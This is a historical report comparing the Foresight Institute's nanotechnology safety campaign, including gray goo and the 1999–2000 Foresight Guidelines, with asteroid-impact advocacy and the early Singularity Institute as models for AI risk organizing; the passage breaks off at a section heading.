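# Nanotechnology and asteroid-impact advocacy as models for the first AI risk organizers

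## The three groups and the dangers they warned about

Around 2000 a handful of people in the United States began to organize around the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than any human. Other small groups had already tried to draw attention to catastrophes that nobody had lived through. Since 1986 the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, had argued that machines able to build things atom by atom were coming and that society should prepare for them. Over roughly the same years a loose circle of planetary astronomers pressed NASA and Congress to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and they eventually got a telescope survey. The AI organizers knew about both efforts. It is easier to document why the astronomers got further with government than how much the AI organizers took from either group.

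Political scientists call people who do this kind of work policy entrepreneurs. A policy entrepreneur spends time, money and reputation to make decision-makers take up a problem, usually along with a preferred remedy. The term covers insiders as well as outsiders, so it applies even to one of the leading astronomers, who was a NASA employee.

### The Foresight Institute

The institute grew out of engineer K. Eric Drexler's ideas about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. (Governments later spent heavily on research called "nanotechnology", but most of that money went to nanoscale materials science instead.) Drexler's central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build structures, possibly including copies of itself. Machines that can copy themselves are called replicators.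 The institute's best-known warning, gray goo, was that escaped replicators could consume living matter as they multiply. This warning doesn't apply to assemblers that only make other products.

The Foresight Institute's website lists Christine Peterson and Drexler as its founders. Other histories add James C. Bennett, and an early issue of the institute's newsletter lists all three as the whole board of directors. The institute's four advisers were Stewart Brand, publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*; the physicists Gerald Feinberg and Arthur Kantrowitz; and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The list is impressive for such a small group, but it includes no chemist, and chemistry was the field that would have to make assemblers work.

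Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, a club of space-settlement enthusiasts, and the money was private. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor paid for two offshoots in 1991. For a sense of scale, one supporter offered a $45,000 challenge grant, which other donors matched by 31 January 1998, according to an old notice reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004*. The institute still attracted corporate support for its 1989 nanotechnology conference, with funding from Du Pont and demonstrations by Silicon Graphics and Tektronix. Foresight Institute's *1989* quotes an attendee who said the meeting had "legitimized" the field.

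### The planetary astronomers

The astronomers had no organization of their own. David Morrison worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, Clark Chapman at the Planetary Science Institute, Eugene Shoemaker at the U.S. Geological Survey and Tom Gehrels at the University of Arizona. They studied near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, put the boundary at orbits that come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or roughly 50 million km from the Earth's orbit.

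All four had careers that did not depend on the hazard. Chapman (1998) writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that Shoemaker's research helped settle a long dispute by showing that Meteor Crater in Arizona and similar craters were impact scars, and that Gehrels had led the study of asteroids' physical properties since the late 1950s. Chapman had received no funding to study the hazard. He thought a better search was worth its cost, but he also wrote, unusually for a campaigner, that many other dangers (mostly medical, accidental or military) deserved more urgent attention.

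In 1991 NASA assembled a 24-member workshop on asteroid impacts, chaired by Morrison. The first chapter of the workshop's report, *Introduction*, lists the members and their employers. Eighteen worked in the United States, eight of them at NASA headquarters, a NASA centre or the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Only two members came from advocacy or membership groups. The group asking NASA for telescopes was therefore, to a fair extent, made up of its own people.

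Far fewer people actually searched the sky. According to Astronomy's *Watching over the night* (2004), Morrison once said that on a typical night a local McDonald's had more people behind its counter than were looking for dangerous asteroids worldwide, but the magazine added that this was no longer true by 2004. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the workshop's 1992 report, said that most of what was known came from a few teams with small telescopes, and estimated that a near-complete census would take more than a century at the then-current rate of discovery. It proposed a network of six larger telescopes for about $50 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them.

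NASA did not build that network. Chapman reports an estimate that in 1998 the agency was spending $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on searches, mostly from a research grants programme of about $10 million that covered all of planetary astronomy. Gehrels's Spacewatch project got a quarter of its budget from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. The astronomers therefore also relied on donations, but they worked in recognized institutions and could apply to an existing grants programme.

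### The Singularity Institute

The third group was the smallest and the youngest. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, the institute's main author, was twenty, self-taught, and held no academic post. The institute did not accept donations until April 2001, after it obtained tax-exempt status. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and in March 2004 it announced a director, Tyler Emerson. A drive that began in December 2005, in which the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000, gives a rough idea of the institute's funding after five years.

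In its tax filings, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A self-improving AI, or seed AI, is designed to improve its own design repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent and remain so as it changes itself. The institute warned of a seed AI that was not Friendly, and its proposed remedy was to build a Friendly one first.

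The word "warned" fits two of the three groups only loosely. Foresight's founders looked forward to molecular nanotechnology, and the Singularity Institute's founders meant to create superhuman AI. Both groups argued for the technology as well as for care with it. Some people accused the astronomers of wanting telescopes, but the astronomers never had to explain why they were promoting the thing they feared, because nobody was in favour of asteroid impacts.

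### Catastrophes with no living victims

Unlike most hazards that governments deal with, these dangers came without injured people or ruined towns, and without the lobby of survivors that sometimes forms. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, the second chapter of the 1992 report, noted that no human death from a falling meteorite had been fully documented and that no large impact had occurred in human history. The nearest thing to a precedent, the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest and, by Chapman's account, killed a couple of people at most.

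The astronomers answered with arithmetic. Their report took as its working case an impact large enough to destroy most of a year's food crops or to kill more than a quarter of humanity, and assumed that one happens every 500,000 years on average. The yearly chance that any given person dies this way is then

1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000.

With the population of the early 1990s, about 5.4 billion, that comes to some 2,700 deaths in an average year, though the workshop stressed that this average is artificial because almost every year has no deaths. The inputs were also uncertain. Chapman and Morrison, in *Risk to Civilization*, recalled that some members of an earlier NASA workshop, in 1981, had put the yearly chance of an impact that would destroy civilization at about 1 in 100,000, five times the later working figure. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, gave a House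 subcommittee an individual risk of about one in a million per year, twice the 1992 number. Still, these estimates differed by no more than a factor of five or so, and everyone agreed on how to measure the risk, because the Moon keeps a record of past impacts and astronomers can count the objects still in orbit with telescopes.

None of the three groups could point to victims, but Drexler and Yudkowsky also had no past accidents from which to estimate the risk, because no one had built an assembler or a seed AI. They had to argue from what physics or computation seemed to permit, and a sceptic could dismiss the whole argument by rejecting its first premise.

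Later writers classed all three dangers as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to the 1992 report, its working catastrophe would threaten modern civilization but not the survival of the species, so whether it counts as existential depends on whether civilization would recover. Much larger impacts, like the one that killed off the dinosaurs 65 million years ago, would clearly count, but even objects half as wide as the one that caused that impact arrive only once in 10 to 30 million years.

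### Four rungs of government attention

"Reaching government" can mean anything from a polite conversation to an act of Congress, so this report compares the groups on a scale with four levels.

The lowest rung is a hearing, at which legislators take public testimony about the danger. Private contact does not count, so when Morrison met about 25 congressional staff members in June 1989, that was only an opening. The second rung is a commissioned study, in which a government body orders an official assessment of the danger or of what to do about it. The third is a funded programme, which provides continuing public money for work on the danger itself. Government funding to develop a technology does not qualify just because someone has warned about that technology. The highest rung is a numerical target in law, against which anyone can check the result.

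The rungs are ranked by commitment and need not occur in order. In the asteroid case, the House of Representatives asked NASA for studies, the second rung, in September 1990, and a House committee held its hearing on the results, the first rung, in March 1993.

In 1998 NASA adopted what became known as the Spaceguard goal, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across within ten years, but sources differ on where the goal came from. Landis and colleagues describe it as a directive from Congress, and Morrison told the subcommittee in 2002 that the House Science Committee had mandated the survey's objective in 1995. Chapman, whose October 1998 account is the closest to the event, placed the goal in the strategic plan of NASA's own space science office. The confusion is understandable, since a House subcommittee discussed the same target at a hearing on 21 May 1998, according to NASA's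 *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008). Neither a committee's wishes nor an agency's plan is a law, but the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 clearly is. It directs NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more, according to a summary by the B612 Foundation, a private group concerned with asteroid deflection.

### Three grades of evidence for borrowing

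Small groups that fear large disasters tend to write guidelines, hold conferences and look for famous advisers, and they would probably do so even if they had never heard of each other. Claims that the AI organizers modelled themselves on an earlier group therefore need sorting by the quality of the evidence, and the history of asteroid-impact advocacy provides an example at each level of quality.

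Chapman, who served on the 1991 workshop that borrowed the name "Spaceguard", says it came from a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. In the novel, governments set up a survey of that name after an asteroid strikes Italy.

Shared people or texts are weaker evidence. Chapman, Shoemaker and Gehrels all attended NASA's 1981 workshop on impacts at Snowmass, Colorado, and later sat on the panel that wrote the 1992 report. In between, Chapman and Morrison published the Snowmass conclusions in a book. Even without any acknowledgement, these links would show that the panel knew the earlier work, but not which ideas came from it and which the panel would have reached anyway.

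Resemblance alone is the weakest grade of evidence for influence, and it can mislead. In June 1980 a NASA advisory meeting proposed that the agency look into the danger from asteroids. The same year, Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues published their argument that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Chapman, who was close to both events and looked for the antecedents, knew of no evidence that the paper inspired the proposal.

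### Timeline, 1980 to 2005

| Date | Effort | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Asteroids | Gehrels starts the Spacewatch project at the University of Arizona |
| July 1981 | Asteroids | NASA holds the Snowmass workshop; its report never appears |
| 1986 | Nanotechnology | Drexler and Peterson found the Foresight Institute |
| June 1989 | Asteroids | Morrison briefs House staff members |
| 1989 | Nanotechnology | Foresight holds its nanotechnology conference |
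| September 1990 | Asteroids | The House asks NASA for two studies |
| January 1992 | Asteroids | Morrison's panel proposes the Spaceguard Survey |
| March 1993 | Asteroids | A House committee hears testimony on the results |
| July 1994 | Asteroids | Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strikes Jupiter |
| 1998 | Asteroids | NASA adopts the Spaceguard goal |
| February 1999 | Nanotechnology | A meeting at Monterey drafts the Foresight Guidelines, a set of voluntary safety rules |
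| June 2000 | Nanotechnology | Foresight publishes the guidelines |
| July 2000 | AI | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| June 2001 | AI | The institute publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* |
| March 2004 | AI | The institute announces Emerson as executive director |
| February 2005 | AI | The institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
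| 2005 | Asteroids | Congress writes the 140-metre target into law |

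## The Foresight Institute and the gray goo warning, 1986 to 1999

Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which set the Foresight Institute's programme, appeared in the spring of 1986. It was a popular science book with an introduction by Minsky, and it presented the benefits and dangers of molecular nanotechnology as consequences of a single ability, putting atoms where a designer wanted them. The Foresight Institute's own history explains the idea by noting that sand differs from computer chips, and diseased tissue from healthy tissue, in how the atoms are arranged. Machines that could control this arrangement would make goods cheap, open up space and repair the body cell by cell. They would also make new weapons, and Drexler covered the dangers in a chapter titled "Engines of Destruction".

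Self-copying connected the two halves. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything a person could hold. A talk on Fourmilab, the website of the software entrepreneur John Walker, uses the example of a vacuum tube containing about 10²³ atoms. At a million atoms per second, the speed Drexler assumed, one assembler would need 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years, to build it. The obvious solution is to have assemblers build more assemblers first, then use them all to make the product. Gray goo was the same process happening in the natural environment, with living things as the raw material.

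Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He reported that people who followed nanotechnology already called this the gray goo problem, but added that the replicators need be neither gray nor gooey. He wrote that such a disaster could begin with "a simple laboratory accident". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004) trace the general fear of runaway machines to writers of the 1910s, but they credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones.

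### The case against a ban

Despite these dangers, Drexler argued against banning the research. He expected companies and armies to keep competing until technology reached the limits set by physics, although nobody could say when that would be. A country that banned the research would drop out of the race without stopping it, because the work would move underground or abroad. The people who obeyed the ban would also be the ones most likely to have built defences. Drexler concluded that responsible people should develop the technology early and that everyone else should use the time to prepare. A review on Foresight International, an Australian website on futures studies, summarizes his reasoning as a need to get better at foresight if we cannot slow the pace of change. The institute presumably took its name from this idea.

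Drexler wanted sealed laboratories for risky experiments, an open consortium to develop the core technology so that rivals would be less likely to suspect a military project, and assemblers that could make only approved products. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991), in the chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, explained how the limit on assemblers would work. Regulators would inspect an experimental device, and once it passed, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply for anyone. This is a sensible way to meet consumer demand within the safety rules, but it does little to stop someone who wants a weapon.

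Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, later restated the case against a ban and quoted the commentator Glenn Reynolds, who noted that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles fell on London in the Second World War. The parallel is weak, because nearly seventy years and much other history separate the two events. The argument doesn't need the parallel, but it does depend on the claim that somebody else would build the technology anyway. That claim was a guess about effort and money as well as physics, because nobody yet knew how to build an assembler. Every competitor can also make the same argument, since each can consider itself the responsible one.

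Bill Joy, a computer scientist who argued in 2000 for giving up such research, criticized the part about defences. He told Freitas that a global shield against replicators looked so dangerous that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. By late 2003, however, he was also talking about giving "the good guys a head start".

### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler illustrated the danger with a calculation, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce. He put the parts of a replicator at fewer than 150 million atoms in total, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. If only the first machine did any copying, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds,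 which leaves room for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736.

Drexler's "over 68 billion" is therefore correct. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would have a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so the whole population after ten hours would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler wrote that if the doubling continued, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and outweigh the Sun and all the planets combined in another four hours. The table shows a check of these claims that treats every atom as carbon and rounds up to whole doublings.

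| Mass to exceed | Kilograms | Doublings | Time from one replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ton | 1,000 | 66 | 18.3 hours |
| The Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 138 | 38.3 hours |
| The Sun and planets | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 157 | 43.6 hours |

The first two claims hold. The "four hours" is right only if counted from the end of the second day. If we count from when the replicators outweigh the Earth, they still have to multiply about 333,000-fold, which takes a little over five hours. The difference doesn't matter, and Drexler himself pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before. That proviso is important because doubling gives only the maximum growth, for a replicator that never runs short of anything. Some readers dropped it. Compute! (1987), a home-computer magazine, repeated the 68 billion figure but described the replicators as feeding on "air or mud".

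### Heat, distance and detection

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, published fourteen years later, Freitas (2000) analyzed what would limit replicators in the wild. He described the paper as a first attempt at a quantitative assessment. "Ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, was his preferred name for gray goo. Freitas was not a hostile critic, since he worked at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build Drexler's assembler.

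Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. It would have to consume living things, because ordinary rock contains too little carbon and energy. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight, compared with 0.03% of the Earth's crust. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so one replicator would need about 109 doublings to convert all of that life's carbon into copies of itself. This would take roughly three hours, close to Freitas's theoretical minimum of about 10,000 seconds.

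Distance is the first limit on how fast gray goo could spread. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about 2 million seconds, or 23 days, to get halfway round the Earth. Freitas noted that whoever released them could shorten this by starting in many places at once, since the time falls with the square root of the number of sites. By that rule, cutting the time to 10,000 seconds would take about 40,000 sites spread evenly over the planet. No laboratory accident would do that, so the fastest version of gray goo would have to be a deliberate attack. Sulfur is also so scarce in living matter and surface rock that it could lengthen the copying time by a factor of up to 41, at least for the designs of the day.

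Waste heat is a harder limit to escape. Freitas assumed that the replicators would give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they processed. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, so at a steady temperature

heat from replicators + heat from sunlight = εσAT⁴,

where T is the surface temperature, A is the Earth's surface area, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Any ceiling on temperature therefore sets a ceiling on how fast the replicators can work. If they warmed the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas thought was close to what climatologists would notice at once, they would need about 20 months to finish. In another of his cases, with 100-second copying and a mean temperature of 27°C, heat starts to limit growth when the replicators weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of all living matter. The last 17 or so doublings then take about seven months.

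Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to deploy defences. His numbers support his claim about detection better than his claim about defence. In the seven-month case, replicators that start from enough places can reach 50 million tonnes within three hours, so almost all the warning comes after they have grown to that size and is useful only if a defence already exists.

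In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had few, but thought the 20-month scenario made no sense. He found a faster and hotter version more plausible because people would eventually notice the goo anyway. Another contributor to the thread suggested releasing dormant seeds as dust over many months, so that billions of small colonies would start growing at once and global temperatures would give little early warning.

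The most damaging objection came from Peter McCluskey, who pointed out that replicators do not have to convert an organism to kill it. Killing might take much less energy, so destruction could spread about ten times faster than the heat limit implies. McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hard part, and gave AIDS and wildfires as comparable problems. Freitas's paper makes the original scenario, in which a single accident destroys the world in days, look very unlikely, but it is less reassuring about planned attacks.

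### Factories without free-living replicators

Meanwhile, Drexler had changed his mind about what a nanotechnology factory would look like. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarizes a design from his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and ten stages of progressively larger machines, all fixed in place, assemble them into a product of about one kilogram in about an hour. Foresight now compares the apparatus to a microwave oven.

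A factory like this lacks most of what gray goo needs. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, another nonprofit, which listed five capabilities that a single tiny goo device would need: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and computers, digesting whatever chemicals it finds, and building copies. The factory's small fabricators can do only the last, and they stop working when someone removes or unplugs them. The center concluded that nobody could create gray goo by accident while developing such factories, though someone might do it on purpose.

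Chris Phoenix, the center's research director, and Drexler made the same case in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. They argued that manufacturers could expand production very quickly without building a machine able to sustain itself in the wild. They acknowledged that someone could build a free-living replicator, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and considered ordinary weapons the greater worry. They also wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

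Freitas had gone further in 2000, when he called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with autonomous foraging replicators built from nonbiological hardware. Neither proposal contradicts the 1986 argument against banning the whole technology. If factories can provide the benefits, a ban on free-living replicators would sacrifice very little. But Freitas noted that someone might build a device even if it is pointless. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made a similar point about hobbyists who write computer viruses.

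By then the phrase "grey goo" had stuck. Michael Crichton used the idea for *Prey*, his 2002 novel about swarms of evolving robots, according to University of Toronto Magazine. In *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release for the new paper, the Foresight Institute called the fear of grey goo "overactive". Drexler, the pioneer in the title, had started that fear himself. He told *Nature* that month that he wished he had never used the term, and in a later letter to readers of *Engines* he blamed a misreading of the book for a taboo that lasted a decade. A milder name might have helped with headlines, but the passage about omnivorous "bacteria" is alarming under any name. Some of Drexler's colleagues were also slow to give up the replicating assembler. In 1999 Merkle, a computer scientist and Foresight director, still called it the most likely route,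 according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999).

### Lessons from the space-settlement movement

The institute took some of its methods from an earlier campaign. In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill designed colonies in space, and enthusiasts founded the L5 Society to promote them. According to the historian W. Patrick McCray in *California Dreamin'*, the society never had more than about 5,000 members, and over two-thirds of them were under 35. Drexler had worked as O'Neill's research assistant. He and Peterson were both active in L5 and found many of Foresight's first members there.

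Foresight's founders borrowed selectively from L5. Bennett told McCray that they had used the space groups as "a mine for lessons learned rather than an exact template" and wanted Foresight to be less of a mass movement.

Foresight accordingly put much of its effort into a few committed people. Its Senior Associates pledged five years of support and could attend small annual gatherings, which sometimes had a work programme. In November 1995, participants worked on putting Foresight's material on the web, analysing fiction about nanotechnology, and computer security, which Foresight considered important for developing nanotechnology safely. In May 1999 the institute invited 200 people to a weekend of brainstorming and planning. The May 2000 gathering would matter to the founders of the Singularity Institute.

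The donors came largely from the computer industry. Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, hoped that future engineers would need such software to design molecules. Most donors were less prominent than Walker. Bennett described the typical donor as a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public, and who gave the institute a few thousand. Peterson told McCray that such people loved the idea of doing with atoms what they already did with bits.

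Foresight also promoted its ideas through newsletters and briefing papers, and Drexler and Peterson wrote a second popular book with Gayle Pergamit in 1991. Academic publishers published the proceedings of two of its conferences. Drexler had argued since *Engines* that linked electronic documents would improve public argument, because readers could see which claims others had answered. Foresight tried this in 1996, after *Scientific American* ran a sceptical article about its latest conference. The institute replied on the web, complained that the writer had offered no technical criticism, and later counted the long debate that followed as evidence for Drexler's argument.

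Foresight aimed the Feynman Prizes at scientists and named them after the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture on very small machines it regarded as the founding text of the field. The first winner, in 1993, was Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a molecular tool for removing hydrogen atoms. In 1995 the prize went to Nadrian Seeman, a chemist who had built cubes and other shapes out of DNA. The prizes let Foresight honour respectable laboratory work as progress towards its own goal, whether or not the scientist shared it. In 1996 Foresight added a grand prize of $250,000, still unclaimed two decades later, for the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device.

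### A community, but few chemists

By some measures the strategy worked well. *Time*, *Fortune* and *The Economist* gave Drexler's ideas friendly coverage. The 1989 conference drew about 150 people, and more than half the talks dealt with policy, computation theory, social consequences or Drexler's own proposals. About 300 people attended the November 1998 conference, according to *MIT Technology Review*, including more than 120 from university or government laboratories and roughly 40 from corporate research groups. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the keynote, and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum.

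But most of these scientists had come to talk about their own experiments. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas was no greater than at the beginning, and if anything lower, because researchers now knew more about building things at that scale. Richard Smalley, the chemist who became Drexler's chief opponent, said Drexler's books had affected the field tremendously but called him "almost a bystander" at his own meetings.

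Computer scientists were easier to convince. Merkle said they were comfortable with self-replicating assemblers because "you can do it on a computer", and admitted that chemists and physicists would take longer. *Nanosystems* won an award from American publishers as the best computer science book of 1992.

Some of the trouble was social. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), an article in *Whole Earth Review*, referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology". Several of Foresight's leaders supported cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Merkle was a director of a cryonics organization, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. In his speech at the 1998 conference, Drexler called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace". He also joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never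 applied for one.

The gray goo warning made it even harder to get scientists to take Drexler's proposals seriously, and the Foresight Institute now concedes that it was a major obstacle. Scientists did not want the public to expect miracle machines that they had no idea how to build, or to blame them for dangers that they considered impossible. Those who thought assemblers would never work had no reason to worry about one escaping or to help write safety rules for them. A small group wrote such rules at Monterey in February 1999.

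## The Foresight Guidelines of 1999 and 2000

The Monterey meeting ran from 19 to 21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute sponsored it jointly with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a sister nonprofit set up in 1991 to do research in the field. People around Foresight had discussed safety rules for more than ten years, but there was still no text that a laboratory could sign. According to Freitas and Merkle, David Forrest, for example, had proposed that developers agree on standards for safe designs and for testing hazardous assemblers.

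### Twelve people in Monterey

Drexler, Peterson and Bennett, Foresight's first board, took part. So did Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, who did much of the later redrafting. Merkle was also a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, according to Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). Glenn Reynolds, whose remark about British rockets Freitas later quoted, taught law at the University of Tennessee. The other six were Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde.

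In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Reynolds described the group as a mix of people from science, defence, environmental work and law. In a January 2000 talk at Stanford, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein called it "a group of people from IMM and Foresight". Both descriptions can be true, but Jacobstein's is more informative about the group's standing. At least five of the twelve had founded or helped to run one of the two sponsors, and the workshop had no authority over any laboratory.

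The group planned to review its draft privately, discuss it at Foresight meetings during 1999 and then release it on the web. Jacobstein (2006) recounts in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that he led discussions in May and November, and that Merkle attached a draft to his June testimony to Congress. By his account, participants were still debating whether the text was ready for a wide audience when Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned *Wired* readers about self-replicating technologies. Freitas then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it.

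Foresight's members discussed version 3.6 in Palo Alto on the weekend of 19 to 21 May 2000, in a session that Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists as "Nano Policy: Preventing Accidents and Abuse". Foresight invited Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and the best-known critic of the research. He suggested, among other things, requiring developers to carry insurance. Because an insurer can charge more for a dangerous design, this would give developers a financial reason to be careful. The published text has a weaker version, in which developers who certify that they follow the rules "could" get discounts on their policies. Compulsory insurance appears only in a list of ways to enforce later versions.

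Version 3.7 came out on 14 June 2000. Readers could comment on individual lines with a program called Crit, which fit Drexler's long-held belief that linked documents would improve public argument. The Foresight Institute's press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), said that full development was still decades away. Five months earlier, Jacobstein had told his Stanford audience that researchers usually guessed about fifteen years.

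### Twenty rules

The Foresight Institute arranged the rules in three lists. Eight general principles deal mostly with conduct and law, seven development principles with how developers should run their projects, and six design guidelines with the machines themselves. One rule, on built-in safety mechanisms, appears in two of the lists, so there are twenty different rules.

The general principles allowed anyone to have the products of molecular nanotechnology, unless a product threatened global security, but allowed tighter limits on the technology for making them. People who misused the technology, by accident or on purpose, would be legally liable and might face prosecution. The drafters also wanted to deny intellectual property, technology and markets to companies and governments that refused to follow the rules. That penalty would work only if those who followed the rules had something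 the others needed.

The first development principle, the most important rule in the document, states that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". No other development principle is an outright prohibition. For example, the drafters only "discouraged" evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems. They also asked developers to copy information without errors, keep replicating systems traceable and study the environmental consequences of their work. Where possible, developers were to share the means of molecular manufacturing only with responsible parties who had agreed to the guidelines.

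### How the safeguards would work

The design guidelines describe ways to build a replicator that cannot survive outside a factory. One is to make it depend on a single artificial fuel, or on an artificial "vitamin", a substance that the machine needs but cannot make or find in nature. Every new copy uses up some of the supply, so if a replicator escapes with enough of the vitamin for ten copies, it and its descendants can make only ten more machines, however fast they work. Drexler's 68 billion copies in ten hours would need 68 billion doses. The safeguard fails if somebody supplies the vitamin on purpose or redesigns the machine to do without it.

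Under broadcast control, a transmitter outside the machine sends the instructions for each step. The machine has no complete instructions of its own, so it stops copying itself when the signal stops, and it has no blueprint to miscopy. Jacobstein wanted devices that switch off by default, and compared the idea to taking a foot off a pedal. A related rule would route control signals through the whole device, so that no part could work by itself if it broke off or was removed.

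Designers could also program a termination date into each device. Reynolds mentions a variant that limits the number of generations. If every machine copies itself once per generation, a limit of ten generations leaves at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, machines. But this works only if each machine passes the limit on correctly. A copy that lost its expiry date through an error would outlast all the others, and its descendants would have no expiry date either.

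Audit trails would record a replicating system's history, such as which machine made which copy or who changed the software. This could help investigators trace an escaped replicator back to its developer, though it wouldn't prevent the escape. Without such records, the rules on legal liability would be hard to apply.

As a safeguard, a replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error turns the blueprint into nonsense. The Foresight Institute explained this more clearly in its 2004 revision, which says that the machine stores and copies the blueprint only in encoded form, and that a single copying error destroys the decoded information.

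A toy example shows why this blocks evolution. Suppose the blueprint is the number 3142, each digit sets one dimension of the machine, and the machine still works if no digit is off by more than one. Each digit has nine possible wrong values, so there are 36 possible single-digit errors. If the machine stores the blueprint in plain form, eight of those errors leave a working machine, which passes the change on to its copies. If a changed machine copies faster than the original, its descendants will soon outnumber the original's. Further errors can then improve them again, which is how bacteria evolve.

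Now suppose that the machine stores 3068 instead. To read its blueprint, it multiplies the stored number by 2,374, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder:

3,068 × 2,374 = 7,283,432 = (730 × 9,973) + 3,142.

With no errors, the result is the same blueprint as before. The table shows what happens when the machine copies one digit too high by one.

| Digit miscopied | Plain blueprint | Stored code | Blueprint after decoding |
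|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4142 (works) | 4068 | 3568 (fails) |
| Second | 3242 (works) | 3168 | 1190 (fails) |
| Third | 3152 (works) | 3078 | 6936 (fails) |
| Fourth | 3143 (works) | 3069 | 5516 (fails) |

All 36 single-digit errors in the stored code produce a machine that fails. Each error replaces the design with something close to a random number instead of changing it slightly, and very few random numbers describe a working machine. In this example each digit has three acceptable values out of ten, so about 0.8% of all blueprints work. With a hundred digits, the share falls to 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Evolution needs a long series of small changes that each leave a working machine, but here the first change almost always produces one that fails.

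A serious design would use a much stronger code than multiplication. Even then, a replicator that builds copies from its own blueprint has to carry the means of decoding it, so a skilled thief who took one apart might recover both the blueprint and the decoder. Reynolds thought built-in protections would probably prevent accidents but only hinder abuse, which he considered the real problem.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found encryption the most interesting idea in the guidelines. He wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to stop viruses from hijacking them. Jacobstein later discussed the safeguards' technical strengths and weaknesses in a talk at Foresight's ninth conference, according to the abstract of his *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*. He could only reason about the safeguards,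 because nobody had a replicator to test them on.

### Self-regulation first

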